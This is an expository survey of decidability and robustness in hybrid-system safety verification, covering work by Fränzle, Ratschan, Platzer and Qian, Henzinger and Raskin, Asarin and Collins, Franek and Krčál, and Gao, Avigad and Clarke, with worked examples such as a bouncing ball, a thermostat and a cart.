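Fränzle's 1999 theorem covers polynomial hybrid automata, in which polynomial equations and inequalities describe the jumps and relate the state at the start of each stretch of motion to the state at its end. One example is the bouncing ball that *In Memory of Oded Maler* (Fränzle, Chen and Kröger, 2019) uses to introduce hybrid automata. The ball falls from 20 metres with an acceleration of 9.81 m/s², and each bounce reverses its direction and cuts its speed by 20%. If it leaves the ground at speed v, its height after t seconds is the polynomial vt − 4.905t².

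For such systems, a computer can work out exactly which states are reachable in k steps, where a step of the ball is one flight and one bounce. The statement "some trajectory of k steps leads to an unsafe state" can be written as a formula about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, and Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any such formula is true. But no single k covers every trajectory. The ball leaves the ground at 15.8 m/s after the first bounce, 12.7 m/s after the second and 10.1 m/s after the third, and every later bounce gives it a new speed.

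Now suppose noise can shift the result of each step by less than ε, without changing the mode. A noisy trajectory can then skip some of the states on an exact trajectory. Let s₀, s₁, ..., sₙ be an exact trajectory in a bounded state space. The exact step from s₀ leads to s₁, but noise can shift the result to the last of the states s₁, ..., sₙ that has the same mode as s₁ and lies less than ε from it. The noisy trajectory takes the next exact step from there and again skips ahead as far as it can. The states it skips from, such as s₁, are the results of the exact steps. Any two of them that share a mode are at least ε apart, because otherwise the earlier skip would have gone further. A bounded state space has room for only finitely many such states, so the noisy trajectory reaches sₙ in at most N steps, where N depends on ε and the state space but not on n.

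If noise can change the ball's speed by up to 0.1 m/s at each bounce, at most 201 such points fit between 0 and 20 m/s. Here, 20 bounces are enough. The noisy ball follows the exact one for 16 bounces, then skips from the 17th speed to the 18th, from the 19th to the 20th and from the 21st to the 24th. On its next bounce, it can take any of the infinitely many later speeds.

A safety check can use this bound. In round n, it sets ε = 1/n and does two things:

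1. It computes the states that the exact system can reach in at most n steps. If any of them is unsafe, it answers "unsafe".
2. It computes the states that the system with noise ε can reach in at most N steps. If none of them is unsafe, it answers "safe".

If neither test gives an answer, the next round begins. The answer "safe" is correct because N noisy steps cover everything the exact system can ever reach. If the system is safe with some positive noise, the check succeeds once ε is no larger than that noise. Unlike the grid argument for maps, this one needs no limit on how much a step can stretch distances, because the computer calculates every step exactly.

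The check runs forever only if the system is safe without noise but unsafe with any noise, however small. For example, without noise, the ball rises to exactly 12.8 metres after its first bounce. Noise of 0.1 m/s could raise this to about 12.96 metres, so the check can confirm that the ball never rises above 13 metres after a bounce. It can never confirm that the ball stays at or below 12.8 metres after a bounce, although this is true without noise. Asarin and Bouajjani's procedure for maps has the same limitation.

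Fränzle also proved that safety becomes fully decidable if the model ignores low-probability effects of noise, much as digital circuit models do. *What will be eventually true of polynomial hybrid automata* (2001) extends the approach to progress properties, which require the system to eventually reach a desired state. Here too, the method can fail only on non-robust systems.

*Approximated Symbolic Computations* (2013) does not assume robustness, on the grounds that robust automata cannot naturally model multistable systems, which have several stable states. If such a system starts on the border between two of them, the slightest noise determines where it settles. Fränzle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the hope for noise-resistant hybrid automata with decidable reachability had remained "mostly elusive".

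### Boxes in place of exact formulas

Exact computation is often impossible for nonlinear systems, because most nonlinear differential equations have no polynomial solution and Tarski's algorithm does not cover functions such as the sine. Ratschan (2017), in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore uses a much broader definition of a hybrid system. Such a system consists of a finite set of modes, a set of possible states, a set of initial states, a relation that specifies the velocities allowed in each state, and a relation that specifies the jumps. A state may allow several velocities, for example all those between 1 and 2, so the model can include bounded disturbances. Trajectories can have any length.

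Ratschan proved in *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* that safety is quasi-decidable for a very general class of these systems. This means that some algorithm never gives a wrong answer and stops on every robust input, but may run forever on other inputs. An input is robust if small changes to the system do not alter its safety. Ratschan had claimed only the weaker property in the title of an earlier paper, *Safety Verification of Non-linear Hybrid Systems is Quasi-semidecidable* (2010).

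Algorithms for such systems commonly work with boxes. The algorithm in *Termination Analysis of Safety Verification for Non-linear Robust Hybrid Systems* builds a graph of boxes, like the grid for maps. If the graph has a path from an initial box to an unsafe one, the algorithm uses interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, to remove states that a trajectory cannot reach, and then checks the refined graph. This search can only prove safety. To recognise unsafe systems as well, a quasi-decision procedure also has to look for trajectories that still reach an unsafe state after small changes.

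Ratschan's example of a hybrid system is a thermostat. While the heating is on, the temperature x follows ẋ = 30 − x, and at 21 degrees the heating switches off. While it is off, ẋ = −x, and at 19 degrees it switches on. The initial temperature is between 10 and 25 degrees, with the heating on or off. Suppose temperatures above 26 degrees are unsafe. With the heating off, all velocities in the box from 25 to 26 degrees are between −26 and −25, so no trajectory can leave this box through the top. With the heating on, the model allows no motion above 21 degrees. The graph therefore has no path to an unsafe box, and the search ends at once.

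Boxes enclose rotated sets poorly. If a system turns a square by 45°, the smallest upright box around the result is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the algorithm draws a new box after each turn, the box is 32 times as wide as the true square after ten turns. This problem, known as the wrapping effect, is a weakness of interval-based refinement. Smaller boxes reduce it, but the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

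Now suppose that temperatures just above 25 degrees are also unsafe. The thermostat is still safe, but its hottest initial state touches the unsafe region. If the initial temperature can be even slightly higher, the system is unsafe, so it is not robust against changes to the initial states. It remains safe under small noise in the velocity, because at 25 degrees with the heating off, the temperature falls by 25 degrees per unit of time. Whether the thermostat is robust therefore depends on which part of the model may change.

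### Three definitions of robust safety

Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, compare three definitions that treat such contact differently. They consider a polynomial differential equation ẋ = p(x), a time limit T, and two bounded semialgebraic sets, I of initial states and S of safe states. Exact safety is a hard problem even with a time limit, because a method that could prove every true safety statement of this form would also decide the bounded Skolem–Pisot problem, a continuous-time relative of the Skolem problem.

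- State robustness: every exact trajectory that starts in I or on its boundary stays in the interior of S from time 0 to time T.
- Dynamics robustness: for some ε > 0, every trajectory of the ε-perturbed system that starts in I stays in S until time T.
- Topological robustness: I lies in S, and every exact trajectory that starts in I or on its boundary is in the interior of S at all times after 0, up to T.

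State robustness implies dynamics robustness. The states reached by time T form a closed and bounded set inside the interior of S, so they are a positive distance from the unsafe states, and sufficiently small noise cannot move the state that far by time T. The converse is false. With the heating off and a limit of 25 degrees, the thermostat has dynamics robustness, but it lacks state robustness because its temperature may start exactly at the limit.

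Dynamics robustness implies topological robustness. If an exact trajectory touched the boundary of S at some time after 0, noise acting before the contact could push the state slightly to one side, into the unsafe region.

The reverse fails again, and Platzer and Qian show this with an object that starts at rest at position 0 and accelerates to the right:

ẋ = v,  v̇ = 1.

The safe states are those with x ≥ 0, and the time limit is 1. Without noise, the position is t²/2, which is positive for all t > 0, so the system is topologically robust. If noise lowers the initial velocity by ε, the position becomes t²/2 − εt, which is negative between times 0 and 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the object is unsafe for 0.02 time units and reaches −0.00005. A smaller ε makes the violation shorter and shallower but never removes it, so the system does not have dynamics robustness.

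It does tolerate noise that starts at zero and grows. If the deviation at time t is less than t/4, then v is at least t − t²/8, and x grows at a rate of at least 3t/4 − t²/8, which is positive for 0 < t ≤ 1. Platzer and Qian generalise the example by allowing noise below εtⁿ at time t. For n = 0 this is dynamics robustness, and larger n restricts the noise more near time 0. They prove that a system is topologically robust if and only if it is safe for some n and some ε > 0.

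Topological robustness is the weakest of the three conditions, so it covers the most systems. It also gives the weakest protection, because a real disturbance, such as friction or a gust of wind, may not be close to zero when the motion begins.

### A cart at the edge of its invariant

The weaker condition is useful for proofs about control programs that run forever. In Platzer and Qian's example, a cart on a line starts at rest at x = 0 and must stay between −2 and 2. At the start of each round, the controller sets the velocity v to −1 if x ≥ 1 and to 1 if x ≤ −1. Otherwise, it may choose any velocity between −1 and 1. The cart then moves at this velocity for at most half a time unit before the next round.

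The standard way to prove safety for an unlimited number of rounds is to use a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. For the cart, we can use the condition that x and v are both between −2 and 2. It holds at the start and implies the safety requirement. We still have to prove that if the condition holds at the start of a round, it stays true throughout the round. This is a safety problem with a time limit of 1/2, and by induction a proof for one round extends to all rounds.

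In this problem, a round can begin at x = −2, on the boundary of the safe set. The controller then sets v = 1 and the cart moves inwards. The round is safe and has dynamics and topological robustness, but not state robustness. A different invariant would not help, because the controller changes only v, so every position that an invariant allows at the end of a round is also a possible starting position for the next one. If the allowed positions are bounded, the starting states always touch the boundary of the invariant.

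With state robustness, each round needs extra margin at the start, which the previous round does not provide. Dynamics robustness avoids this problem, but Platzer and Qian point out that a complete proof system for it is hard to build, because a proof must handle all possible noisy trajectories at once. Topological robustness concerns only exact trajectories, for which a suitable logic already exists.

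The cart also stays between −2 and 2 forever if noise of up to 0.5 affects the rates of change of both x and v throughout every round. An invariant whose rounds have only topological robustness does not guarantee this, because its guarantee covers only noise that fades to zero at the start of every round.

### Splitting the time interval

The logic is differential dynamic logic, or dL, in which users prove statements about differential equations from a small set of axioms. Platzer and Qian prove that dL is complete for topological robustness, meaning that whenever a problem of the form above is topologically robust, dL contains a proof of its robustness and an algorithm can find that proof. The axioms are sound, so every statement provable in dL is true.

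Numerical approximation alone could not give this result. If the object in the example starts at x = 0 but we know this only to within a billionth, we can't rule out a start at −0.000000001, which is unsafe. The proof therefore splits the time from 0 to T at some small s > 0 and uses a different method on each part.

From s to T, the reached states keep a positive distance from the unsafe ones, so a sufficiently accurate polynomial approximation of the trajectories is enough to prove safety on this interval. Earlier work showed that the necessary error bounds are provable in dL.

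The distance to the unsafe states may be zero at time 0, so for times from 0 to s the proof needs a lower bound on how fast the distance grows. A function such as e^(−1/t) is positive at every time after 0, but as t approaches 0 it falls below every power of t. If the distance grew this slowly, no polynomial approximation with an ordinary error bound could show that it is positive. The Łojasiewicz inequality rules out this case for polynomial differential equations and semialgebraic sets. It implies that there are a whole number k and a time s > 0 such that, for every starting point, the distance is at least tᵏ at all times t up to s.

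A similar bound holds for the values of the polynomials whose inequalities define the safe set. The algorithm approximates these values by Taylor polynomials in t. The error at degree k is at most Mtᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!, where M bounds the (k + 1)th derivative, and this is less than tᵏ/2 for small t. The algorithm tries pairs of k and s until exact arithmetic confirms that the Taylor approximation is at least tᵏ and its error is at most tᵏ/2.

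In the example of the accelerating object, the position t²/2 is already a polynomial. It is at least t³ until time 1/2, so k = 3 and s = 1/2 work. From time 1/2 to time 1, the object is at least 1/8 away from the unsafe region, so any approximation with error below 1/8 is enough.

The completeness theorem also covers motion that must stay within a region, such as the thermostat's heating phase, which ends at 21 degrees. In this case, the theorem requires every initial state to move immediately into the region's interior. A thermostat that starts at exactly 21 degrees with the heating on violates this condition.

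### An algorithm that always stops

The search for a proof runs forever if the system is not topologically robust. To get an algorithm that always stops, Platzer and Qian ask the user for a margin m(t), a computable continuous function that is positive at every time after 0. The algorithm then gives one of two answers:

- the system is topologically robust, and here is a proof
- the system does not keep the margin, because an initial state is unsafe or some trajectory comes closer than m(t) to the unsafe states at some time t.

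The algorithm's answer is always correct, and if both statements are true, it may give either. It alternates between searching for a proof and testing more and more starting points and times for a violation of the margin. If the system is not topologically robust, either an initial state is unsafe or some trajectory is at distance zero from the unsafe states at some time after 0. In both cases, the tests eventually find a violation. The δ-decisions for formulas also have an overlap in which either answer is acceptable.

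For the accelerating object, the algorithm must give the first answer if the margin is m(t) = t²/4, since the distance t²/2 is always larger. With m(t) = t, both statements are true, because t²/2 is less than t throughout the interval. The algorithm may then report that the system does not keep the margin, although it is safe. Any constant margin, however small, has the same drawback here, because the distance starts at zero. To be sure of a proof, the user would have to guess how quickly the system moves away from the unsafe region.

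Platzer and Qian's two theorems apply only up to a fixed time limit. Extending them to unlimited time requires a loop invariant like the cart's, and the theorems give no method for finding one. A program could try one candidate after another, but it would never stop if no robust invariant existed. The methods of Fränzle and Ratschan need no invariant and cover trajectories of any length, but they guarantee an answer only if the system as a whole is robust.

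### What a checkable proof adds

If a numerical tool reports that a system is safe, we have to trust the whole program, including its treatment of rounding errors. A dL proof is a list of steps that each apply an axiom or a rule. A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X can check every step, regardless of how the search program found it. A mistake in the search program may waste time or produce an invalid proof, which the checker will reject. We still have to trust the checker and the procedure it uses for polynomial inequalities.

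The dL proof is also exact at time 0, so it can serve as the induction step for a loop. A numerical result that requires the cart to start at a positive distance from the unsafe states cannot serve as that step.

Ratschan had earlier studied barrier certificates, another kind of checkable evidence. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, and the system's trajectories cannot cross that level. Platzer and Qian cite his converse theorems, which show that such certificates exist for systems with dynamics robustness.

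Either kind of evidence may take a long time to find. Platzer and Qian's algorithm stops on every topologically robust problem, but they give no useful limit on its running time. They propose future work on more efficient proof procedures and sharper bounds on how quickly trajectories move away from the unsafe region.

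## Cases in which noise leaves the problem undecidable

In the cases so far, an algorithm could answer every question whose answer stays the same under small noise. Henzinger and Raskin define tolerance to small errors differently, and reachability for hybrid systems remains undecidable under their definition. Random noise can lead to harder questions than worst-case noise. For some systems of equations, requiring robustness makes an easy problem undecidable.

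### Trajectories and tubes

Henzinger and Raskin describe a trajectory by its events and when they occur. If two trajectories have the same events in the same order, the distance between them is the largest difference between the times of matching events. Otherwise the distance is infinite. For example, if event a occurs at times 1, 2 and 3 in one trajectory and at times 0.9, 2.1 and 3.3 in another, their distance is 0.3.

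A tube is an open set of trajectories, meaning that for each trajectory it contains, it also contains all others within some positive distance. An automaton accepts a tube if it accepts trajectories arbitrarily close to every member of the tube, so single trajectories no longer matter. For example, if an automaton accepts when two consecutive a's are between 1 and 2 time units apart, it accepts the same tubes whether or not it also accepts gaps of exactly 1 or 2. An automaton that requires a gap of exactly 1 accepts some trajectories but no tube. A location is robustly reachable if the automaton accepts a tube in which every trajectory leads to that location.

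A rectangular automaton is like a timed automaton, except that the rate of a variable in each location can take any value in a given interval, such as 1 to 2, instead of always being 1. Guards require variables to lie in given intervals, and a reset may pick any value from an interval. A clock that drifts by up to 1% is a variable with a rate between 0.99 and 1.01. Puri's algorithm for drifting clocks does not apply because it concerns drift that shrinks to zero, while the intervals of a rectangular automaton are fixed.

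Exact reachability was already known to be undecidable for rectangular automata, but the proof used an automaton that accepts a single, exactly timed trajectory. Henzinger and Raskin replaced this trajectory with a tube of nearby trajectories.

### A counter stored between two limits

The proof uses two-counter machines. Each counter holds a whole number, and the machine's instructions add one to a counter, subtract one, test for zero or stop. These machines can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts.

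The automaton stores the value of a counter in the delays between a signal and two later events, here called marks. If the counter is 0, both marks come between 1/2 and 1 time unit after the signal. If it is 1, they come between 1/4 and 1/2, and in general the value c corresponds to delays between 2^(−(c+1)) and 2^(−c). Let d₁ and d₂ be the delays of the two marks, and d₃ and d₄ the delays after the next instruction. The automaton requires

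- d₁/2 < d₃ < d₄ < d₂/2 if the machine adds one
- 2d₁ < d₃ < d₄ < 2d₂ if it subtracts one
- d₁ < d₃ < d₄ < d₂ if the counter stays the same.

| Instruction | Counter | Marks must lie between | Marks chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.60 and 0.90 |
| Add one | 1 | 0.30 and 0.45 | 0.32 and 0.43 |
| Add one | 2 | 0.16 and 0.215 | 0.17 and 0.21 |
| No change | 2 | 0.17 and 0.21 | 0.18 and 0.20 |
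| Subtract one | 1 | 0.36 and 0.40 | 0.37 and 0.39 |

All these inequalities are strict, so there is room for error. In the example, we can move every signal and mark by up to 0.001 and the inequalities still hold. A halting computation has finitely many steps, and so finitely many inequalities, which means that errors below some positive bound are always harmless and the computation corresponds to a tube. The tube can be extremely narrow. When a counter reaches 40, both marks must fit into a window of less than half a trillionth of a time unit.

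The automaton can check the inequalities even though it does not control its rates exactly. To enforce d₃ > d₁/2, it starts a variable x somewhere above 0 at the signal and lets it rise at a rate above 1, so x exceeds d₁ at the first mark. x cannot fall until the next signal, after which it falls at a rate below 2. The automaton accepts the new first mark only if x is below 0, and falling that far takes longer than d₁/2. Conversely, any delay longer than d₁/2 is possible if x starts close enough to 0 and the rates are close enough to their limits. A second variable enforces the upper limit in the same way.

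The automaton can therefore reach its halting location if and only if the machine halts. All its guards, rates and resets use open intervals, which exclude their endpoints, so it never tests for equality. Exact reachability is therefore undecidable even for open rectangular automata. If an open automaton accepts a trajectory, it also accepts all trajectories within some positive distance of it. Robust reachability is therefore the same as exact reachability for these automata, and is also undecidable.

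### Accepting every tube

Robust reachability is decidable for timed automata, but Henzinger and Raskin show that robust universality, the question of whether an automaton accepts every tube, is undecidable. Universality matters when an engineer writes a timing requirement as a timed automaton and wants to know whether a system can violate it.

Alur and Dill's older proof stores a counter's value as a number of events and requires each event to recur exactly one time unit later. Henzinger and Raskin instead surround each event with a pair of marks. If the marks occur at times 0.20 and 0.30, the matching event and its own marks must occur between 1.20 and 1.30, for example with marks at 1.22 and 1.28. The next pair must then fit between 2.22 and 2.28. The intervals get smaller but always leave room for another pair. When the machine adds one to the counter, the extra pair goes into the gap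 after the last pair.

For each machine, the proof constructs a timed automaton that accepts every trajectory containing a mistake. To detect a missing event, for example, the automaton guesses which pair of marks has no successor, starts one clock at each mark, and checks that the next configuration has no matching pair between the two times. It rejects only the trajectories that correctly record a halting computation. If there are any, they form a tube, so the automaton accepts every tube if and only if the machine never halts.

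This also refutes a conjecture of Gupta, Henzinger and Jagadeesan, who introduced tubes in 1997. They expected that for every timed automaton, another would accept exactly the tubes disjoint from those of the first. Henzinger and Raskin left open whether ordinary universality, which concerns single trajectories, is decidable for timed automata with open guards.

### Which comes first, the trajectory or the error

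Asarin and Bouajjani proved that reachability is decidable for robust systems. This does not contradict Henzinger and Raskin's theorems, because those theorems use a different definition of robustness.

| | Tubes | Limit reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for "yes" | For some trajectory and some ε > 0, the automaton accepts a tube of width ε around it | For every ε > 0, some noisy trajectory reaches the target |
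| Where the error enters | In the recorded times of events | In the motion, at every step |
| Does the error accumulate? | No, every event stays within ε of its original time | Yes |
| Compared with the exact answer | Can change yes to no | Can change no to yes |
| What an algorithm can confirm | Every yes | Every no |

With tubes, we choose the error after the trajectory, so a computation of a billion steps may have a much narrower tube than one of ten. Every halting computation, however long, has some tube. With limit reachability, we choose the error first, and the noisy trajectory can then be long enough for the error to destroy whatever the system has stored.

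One example is a machine that keeps adding one to both its counters, switches at some freely chosen point to subtracting one from both, and halts only if one counter reaches zero in an earlier round than the other. Without errors the counters stay equal, so the machine never halts, and its rectangular automaton accepts no trajectory and no tube. If noise can shift the automaton's variables by up to 0.001 at every step, the machine can halt. When a counter is at 10, its marks come less than 0.001 after the signal, so noise can change the value to 11. The counters then differ, and the machine halts. With smaller noise, the machine must count higher before this can happen. The halting location is therefore limit-reachable but not exactly reachable, so the automaton is not robust in Asarin and Bouajjani's sense.

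Every halting computation in Henzinger and Raskin's proof tolerates some error, but a computation that never halts may tolerate none. This agrees with Blanc and Bournez's conclusion that undecidability implies sensitivity to infinitesimal noise.

For safety, limit reachability is the more cautious of the two definitions. It counts any exactly timed trajectory to an unsafe state as a danger, while tube acceptance does so only if enough neighbouring trajectories also lead there.

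Proof systems can confirm robust reachability without deciding it. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) introduces a fragment of differential dynamic logic in which every true robust reachability property of a hybrid system has a proof, even if the system runs for an unlimited time.

The theorems about limit reachability also need a bounded state space. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes a result by Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu, who simulate Turing machines with polynomial differential equations. They encode the tape in whole numbers that can grow without limit. The error stays below a fixed ε for the whole simulation, even if small perturbations affect the initial state and the solution. So in an unbounded space, the problem can still be undecidable with a fixed tolerance for error. The survey lists a related open question about noise with the same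 positive lower bound everywhere.

### Random errors on a tape

Asarin and Collins, in *Noisy Turing Machines*, replace worst-case noise with random noise. Before each step, every symbol on the tape independently changes, with probability ε, to a different symbol chosen at random. The noise does not affect the machine's internal state. They study how the probability that the machine accepts a word behaves as ε goes to zero.

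If the exact machine halts after T steps, it visits at most T cells on each tape. For a single tape, the chance that noise changes any of these cells in that time is at most T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁹, this bound is one in a thousand. As ε goes to zero, the probability that the noisy machine gives the same answer as the exact machine approaches one.

If the exact machine never halts, noise determines the outcome. Suppose a head moves right along a blank tape until it finds a symbol. It would never stop without noise, but with noise it usually stops after about 1/√ε steps, or roughly a thousand steps for ε = 10⁻⁶. A machine can be designed to use this head as a timer that runs longer when there is less noise.

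The timer alone is not enough, because we expect about one error in a thousand steps on a thousand cells. The machine therefore keeps three copies of its data and corrects any disagreement by majority vote. The chance that noise hits the same cell in two copies during those thousand steps is about 0.3%, and it goes to zero as ε does.

Such a machine can decide the halting problem in the limit as ε tends to 0. It simulates a given program on the protected tapes, accepts if the program halts, and rejects if the timer runs out first. A program that halts finishes before the timer once ε is small enough, so the probability of accepting tends to 1 if the program halts and to 0 if it runs forever. This is not a practical way to solve the halting problem, because no algorithm can compute how small ε has to be.

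Asarin and Collins prove that the languages a noisy machine can decide in this way are exactly those in the class Δ⁰₂. For such a language, some program outputs a guess and revises it at most finitely many times, and its last guess is always correct. The noisy machine keeps the current guess in its internal state and gives it as the answer when the timer runs out. If the probability of accepting need not converge, but its upper limit must be 1 for words in the language and 0 for all others, the class is Π⁰₂. For a language in this class, some program sends a signal infinitely often exactly when the word belongs to the language. One example is the set of programs that halt on every input. A second program can run the given program on each input in turn and send a signal each time it halts.

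Worst-case noise yields only the co-semidecidable languages, Π⁰₁, a smaller class than either of these. Random noise gives more power because it is predictable on average. Worst-case noise could leave the timer's tape blank forever, so the machine could not use the tape to measure time. It could also change the same distant cell in all three copies, which defeats the majority vote. Finally, a machine under worst-case noise accepts if even one run accepts, whereas under random noise a very unlikely run hardly affects the probability of acceptance.

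The difficulty in Asarin and Collins's problem comes from taking the limit as ε tends to 0, and the problem is much easier for a fixed ε. From any state, either the noisy machine has at least some minimum chance of halting within a fixed number of steps, or it can never halt. An algorithm can identify the states from which the machine can never halt, then simulate all runs for long enough to compute the probability of accepting to any precision. The survey also describes a result by Maass and Orponen that bounded random noise reduces the computational power of many discrete-time analog systems to that of finite automata.

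Randomness at a fixed level can leave reachability undecidable if it does not destroy the information the system stores. In *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models*, Bouyer, Brihaye and colleagues (2020) study hybrid systems that wait for a random time before each jump, while their variables evolve without noise between jumps. The waiting times have continuous distributions, so any exact value has probability zero. Using a proof inspired by Henzinger and Raskin's, they show that no algorithm can decide whether such a system reaches its target with probability 1, even if all its variables grow at constant whole-number rates. Nor can an algorithm estimate the probability with any guaranteed error below 1/2, because the systems in the proof reach the target with probability either 0 or 1. Bouyer and colleagues recover decidability, under further conditions, if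 every cycle of jumps includes one that replaces all the variables with random values independent of the old ones.

### Equations that keep a solution

In *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations*, Franek and Krčál (2014) study systems of equations rather than trajectories. They write n equations together as f(x) = 0 and ask whether, for a given α, every continuous function g that differs from f by at most α at each point has a zero.

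For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the equation x = 0 keeps a solution for every α up to 1. The perturbed function is at most 0 at the left end and at least 0 at the right end, so it equals 0 somewhere on the interval. The equation x² = 0 also has a solution, but x² + α has no zero for any positive α.

The domain of f is a shape made of points, segments, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and f is linear on each piece with rational values at the corners. We can easily check whether f itself has a zero by solving linear equations on each piece. The robust question is harder because g can be any continuous function close to f, and no finite list of numbers describes all such functions.

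Whether it is decidable depends on n and on the dimension of the domain:

| Number of equations, n | Decidable for dimension | Undecidable for dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | any | none |
| 3 | up to 3 | 4 and above |
| 4 | any | none |
| 5 | up to 7 | 8 and above |

The problem is decidable up to dimension 2n − 3 for any n, and in every dimension for even n. For odd n above 2, it is undecidable from dimension 2n − 2 upward. The paper's abstract omits the condition that n is odd. Up to dimension 2n − 3, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for each fixed n. It can also compute the largest α for which a solution survives, because this α must equal the smallest size of f on one of the finitely many pieces.

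The proof treats f(x) as an arrow with n coordinates at each point x of the domain, so a solution is a point where the arrow has length zero. Franek and Krčál take the region where the arrows have length at most α. They keep the arrows on its border, where the length is exactly α, and try to fill the inside with new arrows that vary continuously and never have length zero. A solution survives every change of size α if and only if no such filling exists. For the two equations x = 0 and y = 0 on a disc, the arrows on the border all point outwards and make one full turn around the circle, so every continuous filling has a zero.

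In higher dimensions, the directions of the arrows form a sphere of dimension n − 1. The domain can contain other spheres of this dimension, and a filling wraps each of them around the sphere of directions a whole number of times. These numbers are unknowns, and the border restricts their values. Up to dimension 2n − 3, the possible fillings behave like quantities that we can add, and an algorithm can solve the problem much as it solves linear equations in whole numbers.

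One dimension higher, the conditions can contain products of two unknowns. Čadek, Krčál and colleagues (2013), in *Extendability of continuous maps is undecidable*, show how to build a domain and border that encode any given system of equations such as

3x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ = 5

for the wrapping numbers. A filling exists if and only if the system has a solution in whole numbers. Every system of polynomial equations in whole numbers can be rewritten with products of this kind, and Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such systems have solutions. Skopenkov (2020), in *Extendability of simplicial maps is undecidable*, gives a shorter proof.

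The construction needs an odd n so that the number on the right of each equation can be any integer. This number measures another kind of wrapping, around the sphere of dimension n − 1. When n is even, only finitely many kinds of this wrapping exist, so the conditions cannot encode arbitrary integer equations. *Decidability of the extension problem for maps into odd-dimensional spheres* (Vokřínek, 2014) gives an algorithm for even n, but no bound on its running time is known.

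Allowing an overlap between the two answers does not help in the undecidable cases. Franek and Krčál prove that no algorithm can always choose a true statement from these two:

- a solution survives every sufficiently small change
- some change of size less than 1 removes all solutions.

Both answers are often true at once, and the algorithm could then return either. The result also holds for polynomial equations on the same domains, although Tarski's algorithm can decide whether the exact equations have a solution.

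The domains in the proof can have complicated shapes, whereas engineers usually give each variable a lower and an upper limit, so the domain is a box. Franek and Krčál leave open whether the problem is decidable for equations on a box. If the system also contains inequalities, the problem is undecidable even on a box, because the inequalities can restrict the box to a region with a complicated shape.

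## Deciding formulas over the reals up to an error delta

Franek and Krčál ask whether a solution to a system of equations survives every small change in the functions, and for some systems no algorithm can tell. An easier question is whether the equations have a solution, or at least come within δ of having one. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) proved that an algorithm can always answer this kind of question for any statement about real numbers, including equations, whose variables have bounded ranges and whose functions a computer can approximate. The algorithm finds either that the statement is false or that it becomes true when every inequality is loosened by δ.

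### Real arithmetic and the sine function

Tarski's algorithm decides statements about the real numbers that use addition, multiplication, comparison and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", but it does not handle the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that an algorithm for statements with exponentials exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof that still assumes the conjecture.

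Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable. The only solution of sin p = 0 between 3 and 4 is p = π, and x is an integer exactly if sin(px) = 0. We can therefore use sine to write a formula that is true exactly if a given polynomial equation has an integer solution, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation. This proof needs variables that can be arbitrarily large. If sine applies only to numbers between 0 and some fixed n, the problem is decidable again if Schanuel's conjecture is true, as *Decidability bounds for Presburger arithmetic extended by sine* (2022) notes.

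Gao and colleagues had in mind practical problems such as Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of equal balls, which depends on thousands of nonlinear inequalities. A typical one contains square roots and arctangents and must hold for all values of six variables between 2 and 2.51. Numerical programs can check such inequalities, but they round numbers, so it was unclear what their answers guarantee.

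### Bounded sentences and slack

A real function f is computable if a program can calculate f(x) to any requested precision from sufficiently precise approximations of x. Polynomials, the exponential function, sine and absolute value are computable, and so are the solutions of differential equations with a Lipschitz velocity. Every computable function is continuous. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 is not computable, because an approximation of x = 0 doesn't show which side of the jump x is on. On a closed and bounded domain, a program can compute in advance how precise the approximation of x must be. For sine, an error of 0.001 in x changes the result by at most 0.001.

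A bounded quantifier limits its variable to a closed interval, as in "for all x in [0, 1]" or "there is a y in [0, x]". The endpoints may depend on variables introduced earlier. In a bounded sentence, every variable has a bounded quantifier.

Gao and colleagues write all conditions in the form t > 0 or t ≥ 0. The equation t = 0 becomes −|t| ≥ 0, and "not t > 0" becomes −t ≥ 0. The δ-weakening of a sentence replaces the 0 on the right of each inequality with −δ, so t = 0 weakens to |t| ≤ δ. The δ-strengthening replaces the 0 with δ. Neither changes the intervals of the quantifiers.

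The effect of δ depends on how we write the sentence. The conditions x − 1 ≥ 0 and 1000x − 1000 ≥ 0 are equivalent, but with δ = 0.1 the first weakens to x ≥ 0.9 and the second to x ≥ 0.9999.

The theorem is that, for every bounded sentence φ with computable functions and every positive rational δ, the algorithm stops with one of these answers, and the answer is correct:

- φ is false
- the δ-weakening of φ is true.

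A mirror-image version returns either "φ is true" or "the δ-strengthening of φ is false". Applying either version to the negation of φ gives the other. If all of φ's quantifiers are existential, the two answers in the list are a solver's "unsat" and "delta-sat".

### From a sentence to a number

The proof turns the whole sentence into a single number, a, by the following rules.

| Part of the sentence | Number |
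|---|---|
| t > 0 or t ≥ 0 | t |
| A and B | the smaller of the numbers for A and B |
| A or B | the larger of the numbers for A and B |
| there is an x in [u, v] | the maximum over x |
| for all x in [u, v] | the minimum over x |

In the sentence "for all x in [0, 1] there is a y in [0, x] with eˣ > 0 and y ≥ 0", the best choice for each x is y = x, which gives the smaller of eˣ and x, namely x. The minimum over all x is 0, so a = 0.

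The sentence is true if a is positive and false if a is negative. If a = 0, the answer depends on which inequalities are strict. The sentence in the example is true, but it would be false with y > 0 in place of y ≥ 0. Weakening the sentence by δ adds δ to every t, and therefore to a, so the weakened sentence is true whenever a is above −δ.

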